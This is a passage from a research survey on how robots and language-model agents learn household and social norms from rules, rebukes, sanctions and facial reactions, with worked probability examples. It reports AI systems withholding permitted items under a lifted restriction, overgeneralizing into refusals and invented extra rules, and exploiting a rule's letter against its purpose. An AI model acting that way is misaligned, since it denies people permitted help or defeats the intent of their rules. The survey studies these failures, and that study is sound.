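They tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that did not. They wrote some of the norm sentences themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. Half were about what people should, may or should not do, and half were about how often people do something. The sentences without norms came from simplified Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as mathematics and Immanuel Kant, and from short made-up stories. Some deliberately resembled norms. For example, "Karli yelled in the library" describes the same behavior and place as "You should not yell in the library" without stating a rule.

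The program built a frame for all 100 norm sentences and correctly ignored 131 of the other 135. Olson and Forbus then asked it 94 questions, such as how often someone sings at a recital, and it answered every one correctly.

All 94 questions were about sentences the program had just read, so the perfect score shows that it could extract, store and retrieve what people told it, and that these stages worked together. The score doesn't show how the program would handle sentences from strangers, or whether it could apply a norm to a case nobody had mentioned. The 131 rejections are more useful evidence for judging how the program would work in a robot that hears people talk all day, because the robot should not learn a rule from every story it overhears.

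### Weighing teachers who agree and disagree

Several people may tell the program about the same norm, and it combines what they say using Dempster-Shafer theory. Each sentence distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over three possible answers: obligatory, optional and impermissible. Some of the mass can also go to the full set of answers, which amounts to "unknown".

The program then calculates two numbers for each answer. Belief is the mass that directly supports the answer. Plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it, so it includes the unknown part. If m₁ and m₂ are the masses from two sentences, Dempster's rule gives the combined mass for an answer c as

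m(c) = Σ m₁(a) · m₂(b) / (1 − K), over all a and b whose overlap is c

K = Σ m₁(a) · m₂(b), over all a and b with no overlap

K measures how much the two sentences conflict. Dividing by 1 − K discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest to total 1.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that Ana tells the program not to throw out old newspapers. Her sentence puts 0.8 on "impermissible" and leaves 0.2 unknown. Her flatmate agrees but is less reliable, so his sentence puts 0.6 on "impermissible" and leaves 0.4 unknown. Nothing conflicts, so K is 0 and

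m(impermissible) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92

m(unknown) = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

Belief in "impermissible" is 0.92. Plausibility is 1, because nobody has said anything against it.

Now suppose that the flatmate says the robot should throw the newspapers out, and puts his 0.6 on "obligatory". The conflict K is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which leaves 0.52 to divide by:

m(impermissible) = 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.52 ≈ 0.62

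m(obligatory) = 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23

m(unknown) = 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.52 ≈ 0.15

Belief in "impermissible" falls to about 0.62 and plausibility to about 0.77. By default, the program accepts a norm only if the midpoint of these two numbers is at least 0.9. The midpoint was 0.96 when the flatmates agreed but is now about 0.69, so the program no longer accepts that throwing out newspapers is impermissible. It also doesn't accept that throwing them out is obligatory.

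For every sentence, Olson and Forbus assigned 0.9 to one answer and left 0.1 unknown, without rating their teachers. A single sentence therefore produces a midpoint of 0.95, which is enough for the program to accept the norm. If one other sentence contradicts the first, the midpoint for each side is 0.5 and the program accepts neither.

A third sentence breaks the tie, because two against one gives a midpoint of about 0.91. Under this rule, with these masses, a lead of one sentence is always enough when two answers compete. Eleven sentences against ten also gives about 0.91, although a household that divided hardly seems to have a norm. The program counts sentences, not people, so Ana could outvote her flatmate by repeating herself. It stores the speaker with each sentence, so a later version could discount repetition. Olson and Forbus studied the related problem of hostile teachers in 2023.

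Their example shows another effect of equal weights. A bus driver says you may eat on the bus, two friends say you should not, a stranger says you should, and a sign allows it. The program assigns a belief of 0.47 and a plausibility of 0.48 to both "optional" and "impermissible". The narrow gap between belief and plausibility means that the program has plenty of evidence, and the equal values for the two outcomes mean that the evidence is divided. A passenger would probably trust the driver and the sign over a stranger, but the program weighs all five sources equally.

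The program combines sentences only if they have the same behavior and the same context. Otherwise it starts a new frame. Even if many people forbid eating on the bus, the program gets no evidence about drinking on the bus or eating on a train. This keeps it from overgeneralizing, but someone has to teach it each combination of behavior and place separately. A robot that depends on Ana's patience would probably benefit from using some evidence from similar cases.

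### Household rules in text for language models

Robots that run on current language models need no hand-built dictionary or list of verbs to interpret a stated rule. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models act on rules and other social information in a simulated home. The models, which can also interpret images, controlled a household robot by choosing commands such as "say", "pick up" and "hand over". The benchmark contains 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks. One week follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The models received the household's rules as text.

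A model could do well in that week by relying on prior knowledge of Korean customs instead of reading the rules. To check this, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. They tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 57 combinations of model and episode that passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed ones. In the one failure, Gemini 4 Argon kept searching its memory until it reached its call limit, so the failure isn't evidence of a bias toward the original custom. In another episode, GPT-5.6 Sol used both hands to give an elder an object, as the household's rule required, and used one hand when the rule was reversed.

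The analysis leaves out 20 of the 77 combinations of seven models and 11 episodes because they did not qualify based on the original runs. This selection is right for Kim and colleagues' question because a model that relied on custom would pass under the original rules and fail under the reversed ones. Almost none did. The selection does not guarantee this result, since it did not depend on the reversed runs.

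The 56 out of 57 result can't be used to estimate how often models obey household rules, because the same selection removes the cases where they had already failed. GPT-4o, an older model, qualified in only one of the 11 episodes. It also passed that episode under the reversed rule, which gives it a perfect record in this analysis, but it passed only 37% of the 100 scored episodes in the Seollal week. The other six models passed between 77% and 87%. These pass rates are a better guide to how the models perform when they have household rules to follow, though some failures were mistakes in execution, such as writing a reply without using the command that speaks it aloud.

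The reversal test also covers only the last step of DIARC's process, using a stated rule in a plan. The benchmark supplied the rule in writing for every episode of the week, so the models did not have to process speech, identify the rule in it or select it for storage. Its results come from one simulated family.

Elsewhere in the benchmark, the models did best at tasks that included changing course when a person corrected an action in progress. On average, they passed about 88% of these in the three weeks that cover ordinary households. They had more trouble following household rules. Four of the 15 skills, including this one, accounted for 43% of the cases in those weeks in which the strongest models aimed at the wrong thing. Each rule also comes with a goal that the robot still has to reach, so refusing to act counts as a failure.

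In one Seollal episode, Emma asks for something filling before an exam. The household forbids eating seaweed soup before an exam. Food from the ceremony table had been off limits, but Grandma has since said that everyone may share it. The robot avoided the soup in all eight runs that Kim and colleagues describe, but in four of them Emma never got the rice cakes she was allowed to have. In two of those four runs, the model withheld the rice cakes because it was still applying the restriction that Grandma had lifted.

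## Working out the rule behind "don't do that"

A rebuke such as "don't do that" doesn't include a rule, so the robot has to infer one by comparing the actions that drew a rebuke with those that did not. Usually several rules separate the two groups. If the robot picks one that is too broad, it overgeneralizes and refuses harmless tasks, while a rule that is too narrow makes it undergeneralize, so the person has to object again in a similar situation.

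### Five rules that could explain one rebuke

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot considers five rules: never discard this mug, any mug, Ana's things, anything at all, or red things. It starts out treating them as equally likely. It also assumes that Ana rebukes it with probability 0.9 when it breaks her rule, and with probability 0.05 when it does something she permits, perhaps because she misread what it was doing.

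The robot throws away a blue mug that belongs to nobody, and Ana says nothing. Then it starts to throw away her red mug, and she rebukes it. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the starting probability of each candidate rule by the probability of these two reactions if that rule were the real one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Ana said nothing when the blue mug went into the bin. If her rule covered any mug, or anything at all, she let a violation pass, and her silence has a probability of 0.1. Under the other three rules the act was permitted, and her silence has a probability of 0.95. All five rules forbid discarding the red mug, so her rebuke has a probability of 0.9 under each of them.

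"This mug", "Ana's things", "red things": 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.171 each

"Any mug", "anything": 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018 each

After rescaling, the first three rules each have a probability of about 0.31, and the other two about 0.03. The difference comes entirely from Ana's silence over the blue mug, because the rebuke fits all five rules equally well.

The next day, the robot reaches for Ana's white plate and she rebukes it again. Only the rules "Ana's things" and "anything" forbid that, and the probability of "Ana's things" rises to about 0.82.

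| Rule: never discard... | After the red mug | After the white plate | After the plate, if the silence counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| this mug | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| any mug | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Ana's things | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| anything | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| red things | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The last column assumes that Ana was out of the room when the blue mug went into the bin. Her silence is then equally likely under every rule, so the robot cannot tell whether it must spare Ana's things or everything. If it thinks there was an even chance that she was watching, the probability of "Ana's things" is about 0.59 and that of "anything" is about 0.33. A robot that always treats silence as permission will therefore be overconfident, while one that never does may conclude that it can't throw anything away. Silence is imperfect evidence even when the teacher is watching,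 since the people who supervised Wang and colleagues' robot arm let some of its failures pass.

The result also depends on which rules are on the list. "Never discard anybody's things" is missing, although it fits all three events as well as "Ana's things" does. If the robot had started with it as a sixth rule, the two would now have a probability of 0.45 each, and no further rebuke over Ana's belongings could favor one over the other. Without it, the robot assigns a probability of only 0.09 to having to keep her flatmate's green bowl. The robot could also ask, using the same probabilities to help choose the question.

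### Rules about who owns what

The robot that Tan and colleagues built can learn rules that mention owners. A rule in their system looks like this:

forbid trash if ownedBy any

One such rule forbids the robot from throwing away an object that belongs to anybody it knows of. Other conditions can refer to properties such as an object's colour or the area it is in, and the robot treats any action as allowed unless a rule forbids it. Because the robot is rarely certain who owns an object, a rule can apply to a degree. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and Alexis is the only person it knows, the rule against throwing the wallet away applies with a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys the rule if that number is above a threshold set by its user.

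People can teach the system through examples, such as "Don't throw this wallet away", or by stating a general rule. It handles each kind of teaching with a different procedure:

1. When someone forbids an action on a particular object, the robot starts from a rule with no conditions, such as "never throw anything away". It adds conditions in search of a version that still covers the forbidden object but covers as little as possible of what people have allowed. If the best version is good enough, the robot adds it to its rules and deletes any that are now redundant.
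2. When someone allows an action that an existing rule forbids, the robot looks for a narrower version of that rule that includes the allowed object and as few forbidden ones as possible. It then subtracts the narrower version from the original rule.
3. When someone states a prohibition as a general rule, the robot adds conditions if the rule would otherwise forbid things it knows to be allowed, and then stores it.
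4. When someone states a permission as a general rule, the robot narrows it to avoid known prohibitions, and then subtracts it from its existing rules.

After the blue mug and the red mug, this search would have no basis for choosing "Ana's things" over "red things", because neither rule covers anything that Ana has allowed. The search keeps only one rule, whereas the Bayesian calculation keeps both as possibilities. If the search keeps "red things", the robot adds another rule when it is rebuked over the white plate, and it continues to spare red things until somebody lets it throw one away.

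Tan and colleagues let the robot narrow a stated rule but never widen it, because they assume that people leave out details the context supplies but do not say something more specific than they mean. This assumption follows the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch people's stuff". The restriction protects the robot from overgeneralizing, but it also means that a rule about Ana's things will never cover her flatmate's bowl unless someone teaches the robot about the bowl too.

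### Changing the rule or changing the facts

Sometimes a person forbids something that the robot's rules allow. The rules may be incomplete, or the object may have an owner the robot didn't know about. Tan and colleagues use a simple cut-off to choose between these explanations. If more than 10% of what people have told the robot conflicts with its rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its estimate of who owns the object:

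P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

For example, suppose that Ana is the only person the robot knows, that its only rule is not to throw away owned objects, and that it thinks a cup is 25% likely to be hers. She tells it not to throw the cup away. P(forbidden | owned) is 1 because the rule forbids throwing the cup away if it is hers, and P(forbidden) is 0.25 because the robot has no other rule that could forbid it. The robot therefore becomes certain that the cup is Ana's. If it also had a rule against throwing away red things, and the cup were red, P(forbidden) would be 1 and the robot's estimate would stay at 25%, because the colour would already explain her instruction.

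The jump from 25% to certainty is too large because the formula does not account for mistaken rebukes, which the mug example allowed for with its probability of 0.05. The 10% cut-off is also makeshift. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to calculate the probabilities of rules and owners together, but they had no principled way to decide in advance how likely each rule was.

### How well the ownership rules worked

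Tan and colleagues measured the system's accuracy in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three simulated people owned five blocks each and nobody owned the rest. The robot had to learn three norms: not to throw away anything owned, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. It learned them from permissions and prohibitions that covered all, half or a quarter of the blocks. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 75%, but the table of results and the later discussion both use half.)

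When the robot was certain who owned what, its rules were right 99.5% of the time with examples for all the blocks, 94.5% with half and 78.7% with a quarter. When it was only 40% to 80% sure of the owners, the figures were 88.9%, 84.2% and 76.1%. A robot that treated every action as allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

The 99.5% measures only how well the rules summarized the examples, since no block was left over to test them on. The results with a quarter of the blocks are the best guide to how a robot would do after only a few rebukes, and they look worse when measured by F1 score, which falls when rules omit real prohibitions or include false ones. That score was 0.52 out of 1 even when the owners were known. Tan and colleagues also read the rules and found that, with certain ownership and at least half of the examples, they generally meant much the same as the real norms.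 With fewer examples or uncertain owners, the meaning tended to differ considerably, which the researchers expected because many rules fit a small set of examples.

In another simulated test, the robot had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks without knowing any norms or owners beforehand, while a simulated teacher corrected each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes on each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away.

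Here the robot recorded every uncorrected decision as right. That was safe because the teacher objected to every mistake, including when the robot wrongly left a block alone. But Ana will probably notice a missing mug sooner than an empty can the robot failed to throw out. A prohibition that is too broad could then last a long time, since the robot never performs the action that would show her the error.

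In another scene of Tan and colleagues' film, the physical Baxter robot already knew who owned the blocks on its table. A person forbade it to pick up three owned blocks and let it pick up an unowned one. The robot then refused to pick up another owned block. The film shows that the method can run on a real robot, but one success with known owners is little evidence of how often it would find the right rule.

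### Learning a rule and its words together

People often add a few words to a rebuke, but the robot may not know all of them. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, built a software agent that learns new words and a rule from the same corrections. In a simulated world, the agent must stack ten coloured blocks into one tower, following rules it doesn't know. A simulated teacher corrects it with remarks such as "No, put red blocks on blue blocks". Colours stand in for the properties that matter in a warehouse, where a rule might forbid putting heavy things on top of eggs.

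The teacher's remark could mean that every red block must sit on a blue block, which would still allow a green block on a blue one. It could also mean that every blue block must have a red block on top, which would rule that out. In speech, stress would usually show which rule the teacher meant, but the agent receives only text. The agent can measure the red, green and blue light from a block, but it starts without any colour words, so it can't tell which measurements people call "red".

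The agent gets around this by considering what it has just done. A correction makes sense only if the action broke the rule, so a red block on a yellow one points to the rule about red blocks, and a green block on a blue one points to the rule about blue blocks. The agent calculates how well each rule and each combination of colours fits the correction:

P(correction | r, b, M) · P(r | F₁) · P(b | F₂)

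M is the rule the teacher may have meant. r is whether the top block is red, b is whether the block beneath it is blue, and F₁ and F₂ are the light measured from the two blocks. The first term is 1 if the action would break rule M given those colours, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 80% sure that the top block is red and only 10% sure that the one beneath is blue. The rule about red blocks gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, because the action breaks it only if the top block is red and the lower one is not blue. The rule about blue blocks gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. After rescaling, the agent is about 97% sure that the teacher meant the rule about red blocks, and equally sure that the top block is red. It stores the block's measurements as a probable example of "red". At the start, when the agent gives every colour a probability of 0.5, both rules get 0.25, and it needs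 more corrections to tell which one the teacher meant.

Where the teacher points also matters, because the teacher uses the same words for two kinds of mistake. If the tower breaks the rule, the teacher points at the tower. If the tower is still fine but a remaining block has nowhere left to go, the teacher points at that block. Suppose the agent has put a green block on a blue one. If the teacher points at the tower, the rule is that blue blocks need red ones on top. If the teacher points at a leftover red block, the rule is that red blocks must sit on blue ones, and the agent has just covered the last place where the red block could go.

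Appelgren and Lascarides compared the agent with two others. One did not repeat a corrected action but otherwise moved at random and remembered nothing from one tower to the next. The other heard only "no" and saw where the teacher pointed, so it is the closest of the three to a robot that hears "don't do that". When the teacher pointed at the tower, this agent could conclude only that blocks coloured like the top one must not sit on blocks coloured like the one below it. When the teacher pointed at a leftover block, it found two possible rules and tried to break one of them to see whether the teacher objected. Testing rules this way is efficient with blocks, but Malle and colleagues wanted robots to avoid this kind of experiment on people.

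Each agent built 50 towers under each of four sets of rules. The agent that used the teacher's words needed fewer corrections than the others on all four, and in most cases it ended up making almost no mistakes. The agent that heard only "no" did that well only when there was a single rule, and by then it had learned 25 narrow rules about unnamed colours, while the agent that used the words had learned the one real rule. The words helped most when three rules all mentioned red, because what the agent learned about red applied to every rule. When the three rules shared no colours, its lead was much smaller.

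These results come from ideal conditions. The teacher never errs and catches every mistake the agent makes, and the agent knows in advance which two patterns a rule can follow, so each sentence leaves it only two rules to choose between. Ana's "don't do that" leaves many more possible rules. Still, the experiment shows that a bare rebuke can make a rule harder to learn. Without the general words in the correction, the agent undergeneralized and had to learn the same rule piece by piece.

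### What language models infer from sanctions

A current language model can write its own candidate rules, so nobody has to supply a list. In Li and colleagues' simulated communities, each model recorded its beliefs about the hidden norm as it worked. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they tested, to grade all these beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol had much more trouble finding the norm than following it. It finished its task without a violation in 90.7% of episodes when the researchers told it the norm, but in 44.0% when it had to work the norm out.

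The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 of the 200 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. They learned even less from watching other agents behave correctly than from seeing them penalized. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another social group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but changed its mind only when it was penalized itself. With the probabilities from the mug example, two such moves would have cut the odds of that belief by a factor of about 90. Because every violation in this simulation draws a penalty, one unpenalized move should have been enough to rule the belief out.

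The set-up may account for part of this failure. According to the appendix, the prompt stated in words when a model had been penalized, whereas other agents' penalties appeared as marks in the picture of the scene. The input also included only the last ten steps and up to five earlier penalties, so a long run of harmless moves soon dropped out of it. Training did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

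The models also inferred too many rules. When Li and colleagues split the final beliefs of Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, into separate rules, 43% of those rules were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it. In one case the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. The mug example leaves out this kind of overgeneralization, in which the learner finds the right rule but adds others to it.

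*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency among software agents that debate exam questions in text. Each community has an arbitrary norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If a newcomer's message breaks the norm, the other agents reply only "No response." The newcomer, a small language model, mostly failed to learn the norms from a record of past debates, so the researchers added a component that analyzes the debates and rewrites the newcomer's messages to fit the norm.

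Two versions of this component explicitly revise their guesses by prompting a model to test the previous guess against all the examples, decide whether it was too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and write a better one. This is close to what Ana's robot needs, but Wynn and colleagues did not test the revision step separately. The nearest comparison covered six norms and used the same model inside the component. A version with the revision step complied 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.1% for one that only summarized the norm and applied it. But the version with revision also estimated what each of the other agents believed, and it used five model calls per update instead of one. Its results varied greatly from norm to norm. Across the full set of norms, the version that did best on average never stated a rule and only imitated the other agents' messages.

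Agents that learn norms by imitation can also pick up habits that aren't norms. Wynn and colleagues showed this by giving individual agents harmless habits, such as using a star symbol or the invented word "velmish". The better a component followed the norm, the more of these habits it also copied. One correctly identified the lightning bolt as required, but its written rule also required the star, "side" and "velmish". When the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomers did not become more selective. With the strongest model in the component, the newcomers' accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half.

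A learner could have ruled these habits out, because agents without a given habit still received answers. By the same reasoning, Ana's silence over the blue mug counted against "any mug". Li and colleagues found less copying when they gave every other agent an irrelevant habit. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, Li and colleagues had chosen norms on which the model already scored perfectly, so the test provides little evidence about norms that are harder for it.

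### The letter and the purpose of a norm

All these systems look for a rule that fits the cases they have seen. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that this is not enough, because competent people also use a norm's purpose, or "spirit", to judge when the norm applies. Drivers stop at a red light, for example, but they don't wait forever at a broken one. A delivery robot should normally wait before crossing a road, but one in Pittsburgh waited at a dropped kerb and blocked a wheelchair user who was crossing and had no other way off the road.

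They argue against learning from examples alone because praise and blame need not come with a reason. A record of which actions people praised or blamed therefore fits many rules, and a program that maximizes reward may exploit one that fits the record but misses the point. In their example, a sign by a plate of cookies reads "Take One". If each colleague takes one cookie and the host then takes the plate with all the rest, nobody has technically broken the rule. Adding exceptions may not help, they argue, because the rule's limits depend on understanding the situation, not only on describing it more fully. They recommend that robots combine learning from data with common-sense reasoning.

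Suppose Ana's red mug falls and shatters. A robot that is 82% sure of the rule "never discard Ana's things" has good reason to leave the pieces on the floor. "Never discard what somebody wants to keep" would have served Ana better, and it fits the blue mug, the red mug and the white plate just as well as the first rule. More rebukes over intact belongings will not help the robot learn which rule she meant.

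But the example also suggests a limit to the argument. If the robot's list includes the rule about what people want to keep, the robot can identify the broken mug as a doubtful case and learn from the next example or from a question. The problem is then more that its candidate rules leave out purposes than that it learns from examples. Purposes have to come from somewhere else, such as a reason Ana gives or general knowledge of why people mind losing things.

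Tan and colleagues' robot has only a little of this. Unlike a list of forbidden objects, it can represent the reason "because it's Casey's". But if Ana told it to throw the broken pieces away, it could make an exception only in terms it already has, such as owner, colour and area. It might conclude that it may throw away anything on the floor, including a mug she has put down beside her chair. Something close to the cookie trick happened on film when the robot accepted a second user's claim to an object. The robot threw the object away without breaking any of its rules, but the first user lost the protection the rule was supposed to give.

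The other systems do not really test the argument. Appelgren and Lascarides replaced weight and fragility with colours, so their rules have no purpose for an agent to discover. A packer who knows that heavy things crush eggs can work out what to do with a bag of crisps, but "put red blocks on blue blocks" gives no reason that could be applied to a new object. Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues used only arbitrary norms. The low scores therefore show that models have trouble working out what an unfamiliar norm requires. A model that can't work out a zigzag queue may still be able to infer why Ana wants to keep her plate, because people have written a lot about why they mind losing things. It is less certain that the model would act on that inference while clearing a table, since Zhao and colleagues' simulated planners broke most of the familiar norms that nobody had mentioned.

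## Disapproval shown by face, gaze and gesture

Ana may also frown without speaking when the robot lifts her mug. Researchers call a reaction like this implicit feedback, because it shows whether she approves even though she did not mean it to teach the robot. Frowning takes her no effort, whereas giving an instruction or a score interrupts what she is doing.

To learn from the frown, the robot has to take four steps. It first finds her face in the camera image and measures it, often with OpenFace, a free program that estimates where she is looking, how she is holding her head, and how strongly she is moving particular facial muscles. It then classifies the reaction, for instance as approval or disapproval. Next it decides whether she was reacting to the robot or to something else, such as a message on her phone. Finally, it assigns the reaction to one of its recent actions.

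An early study of people teaching a robot, *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), reported that participants frowned and looked away after the robot's mistakes, and smiled and nodded after its correct actions. It also reported that some participants were much more expressive than others, and that some reactions did not fit the pattern. Later studies have had the same two problems.

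### Learning from people who were not asked to teach

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a program could learn from the faces of people who did not know they were teaching it. In its simulated game, Robotaxi, a bus drives around a grid, earning $6 for picking up a passenger and losing $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, each watched three rounds. To make them care about the result, the researchers had them hold poker chips worth real money, and added or removed chips according to the bus's earnings. The bus sometimes headed for passengers and sometimes for roadblocks or parked cars.

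The researchers first tested whether people could do the task they intended for the program. Each of the six authors watched recordings of the participants' faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three object types by value. A score of 1 meant the right order, −1 meant the reverse, and guessing would average 0. The authors averaged 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than guessing.

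They then trained a neural network to estimate from a participant's face and head movements which of the three payoffs the bus had just received. The program combines these estimates over a round to work out the ranking:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is one of the six possible rankings, q is the event, and x is the participant's reaction to it. If the bus hits a certain type of object and the participant frowns, the rankings in which hitting that type is undesirable become more probable.

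The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on new rounds with the same 17 people. The researchers also tried it on ten new people, with the bus changing its driving as it learned from their reactions. The bus did better than a randomly driven one in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving. This second test was informal, with unpaid friends of the researchers watching at home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

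In a later test, 14 of the original participants watched a physical robot arm sort drinks cans into a recycling bin, sometimes picking up the wrong object. The researchers adapted the network to distinguish only good from bad, and averaged its output over each attempt and all the participants. Its ranking of eight attempts agreed fairly well with the true one (0.70 on the same scale). This shows that the network could transfer to a new task, but since the participants were not new, it doesn't show that the network could do so with new people. The eight averages were close together, between 0.045 and 0.163. They show which attempts people preferred, but don't provide a cut-off below which an attempt was unacceptable.

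Cui and colleagues' program detected that something had gone wrong and worked out which kinds of object to avoid. But it was told in advance that the type of object mattered, so it only had to choose among six rankings and did not have to work out how broadly the disapproval applied. It learned which objects cost the participants money, and the test did not require it to learn a norm.

### Matching a reaction to its cause

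In Robotaxi, people tended to start reacting between 2.8 seconds before an event, when they saw it coming, and 3.6 seconds after it. Reactions outside the laboratory can take much longer. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks to make coffee, with no researcher standing by. Forty-nine people used it and saw 43 errors, some of which the researchers had planned, such as brewing without a cup. People visibly reacted to all but one of the errors, but on average they took 18.8 seconds from the moment they could first have noticed, long enough for Ana's robot to put down the mug and move on to the plates. The delays varied widely, and a few very slow reactions probably raised the average.

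One way to assign a reaction is to compare how well each recent event explains it:

P(event i | frown) ∝ g(tᵢ) · vᵢ

In this formula, tᵢ is the time since event i, g is how common delays of that length are, and vᵢ is the probability that the event would make Ana frown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she frowns two seconds after the robot lifts her mug and 12 seconds after it stacks her plates, and that both were equally likely to annoy her. If two-second delays are 100 times as common as 12-second ones, the robot can be 99% sure that the mug was the cause. If they are only twice as common, it can be 67% sure. If her phone also lit up two seconds before the frown and was just as likely to annoy her, the probability that the mug was the cause falls to about 50% in the first case and 40% in the second.

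People in the hallway also reacted to their phones, their companions and passers-by. They smiled at 60% of the errors, but in 62% of interactions they also smiled when nothing was going wrong. They looked away after 23% of the errors, but in 56% of interactions they also looked away at other times, so an averted gaze was poor evidence of disapproval. They grimaced at 21% of the errors and at no other time, so a robot that relied on grimaces would have raised few false alarms but missed about four errors in five.

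Even when people react to the robot, it may not have made a mistake. Some people thought the arm had made an error when it gripped a cup tightly, though Stiber and colleagues had designed it to grip that way. Three of the seven people who returned reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. The reactions seem to show that the robot did something unexpected, whether good or bad.

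People's words were often more informative. In groups, people made useful comments on 96% of the errors, compared with 15% when alone. Some comments explained what had caused the error. If Ana complains to her flatmate that the robot has taken her mug again, the robot could learn more from overhearing her than from her frown. Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze and the surrounding scene to identify what caused a reaction, and giving more weight to reactions that several people share, but they did not train a program to do this.

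### Detecting errors from the faces of new people

Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, trained programs to detect errors from the reactions of 25 people watching short videos in which a robot failed, a person failed, or nothing went wrong. The participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks, while an ordinary webcam filmed them. When tested on people whose reactions were not in the training data, the best program was right 65.8% of the time using the neckband and 60.6% using OpenFace measurements from the webcam. About 58% of the video frames showed people reacting to nothing in particular, so a program that always answered "no error" would have been right nearly as often as the one using the webcam.

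Accuracy with the neckband rose to 84.7% when the researchers trained a program on 5% of a person's data and tested it on the rest. They picked the 5% at random from the same viewing session, so the program may have been trained and tested on different moments of the same reaction. It might do worse on the same person a week later. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success across different interactions with the same person, but its models were not tested on new people.

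Even a detector with 85% accuracy would raise many false alarms if the robot usually behaves well. Suppose that one action in 20 is an error, and that the detector catches 67% of errors but also wrongly flags 33% of correct actions, which is close to the neckband's performance with new people. Only about one alarm in ten would be real. If the detector caught 85% of errors and wrongly flagged 15% of correct actions, fewer than one alarm in four would be real. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) also warns that reactions are ambiguous without context and can lead to false positives, and notes that earlier studies mostly measured performance afterwards, on recordings.

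### Detecting an error and learning a norm

The studies by Parreira and colleagues and by Stiber and colleagues, and the one on successive errors, are about whether something went wrong. None tests whether a robot can tell from a reaction which norm it broke. Parreira and colleagues define errors as "actions not as intended", such as a robot falling over while playing soccer. By that definition, a robot that neatly drops Ana's mug into the bin has made no error.

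People may not frown when a robot breaks a norm. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot insulted people, cheated or swore during a card game. The insults and cheating left people with negative feelings, but they found the swearing amusing, so a robot that treats smiles as approval would learn from such reactions to swear.

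Even a correctly detected frown is weaker evidence than a rebuke. With the 67% and 33% rates, a frown doubles the odds that Ana objects to what the robot did. The rebuke in the earlier mug example multiplied the odds by 18, so the robot would need about four independent frowns to be as sure. Even then, it would not know whether she wants to keep this mug, all her things or everything red. A frown is therefore more useful to the robot as a reason to stop or look for more evidence than as a way to learn the rule.

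### Differences between people, over time and between cultures

The same person's reactions can also fade. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents two sets of recordings that pair people's reactions with scores they gave deliberately. In one, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot, Nao, and rated it by pressing keys. In the other, a tabletop robot called Shutter photographed 40 people, who rated what it did.

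The Nao players' faces were more active when the robot came over to help in the third and fourth games than in the last two. The robot also helped differently in the last two games, which could explain part of the drop. But the players' faces had already become less active between its first visit in the third game and its last visit in the fourth, while its strategy stayed the same. With Shutter, people became slightly less expressive over the session, although the trend was weak. A robot that treats a calm face as approval could rate its behavior as improving when Ana is only getting used to it. Candon and colleagues recommend that programs account for the history of an interaction, as a robot also should when it interprets spoken feedback.

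They also caution that similar expressions can mean different things in different cultures and situations. The studies here provide little evidence about how much this matters. Cui and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for groups poorly represented in the training data, and their participants were aged 18 to 28. Parreira and colleagues recruited people of 11 nationalities but did not compare accuracy across nationalities.

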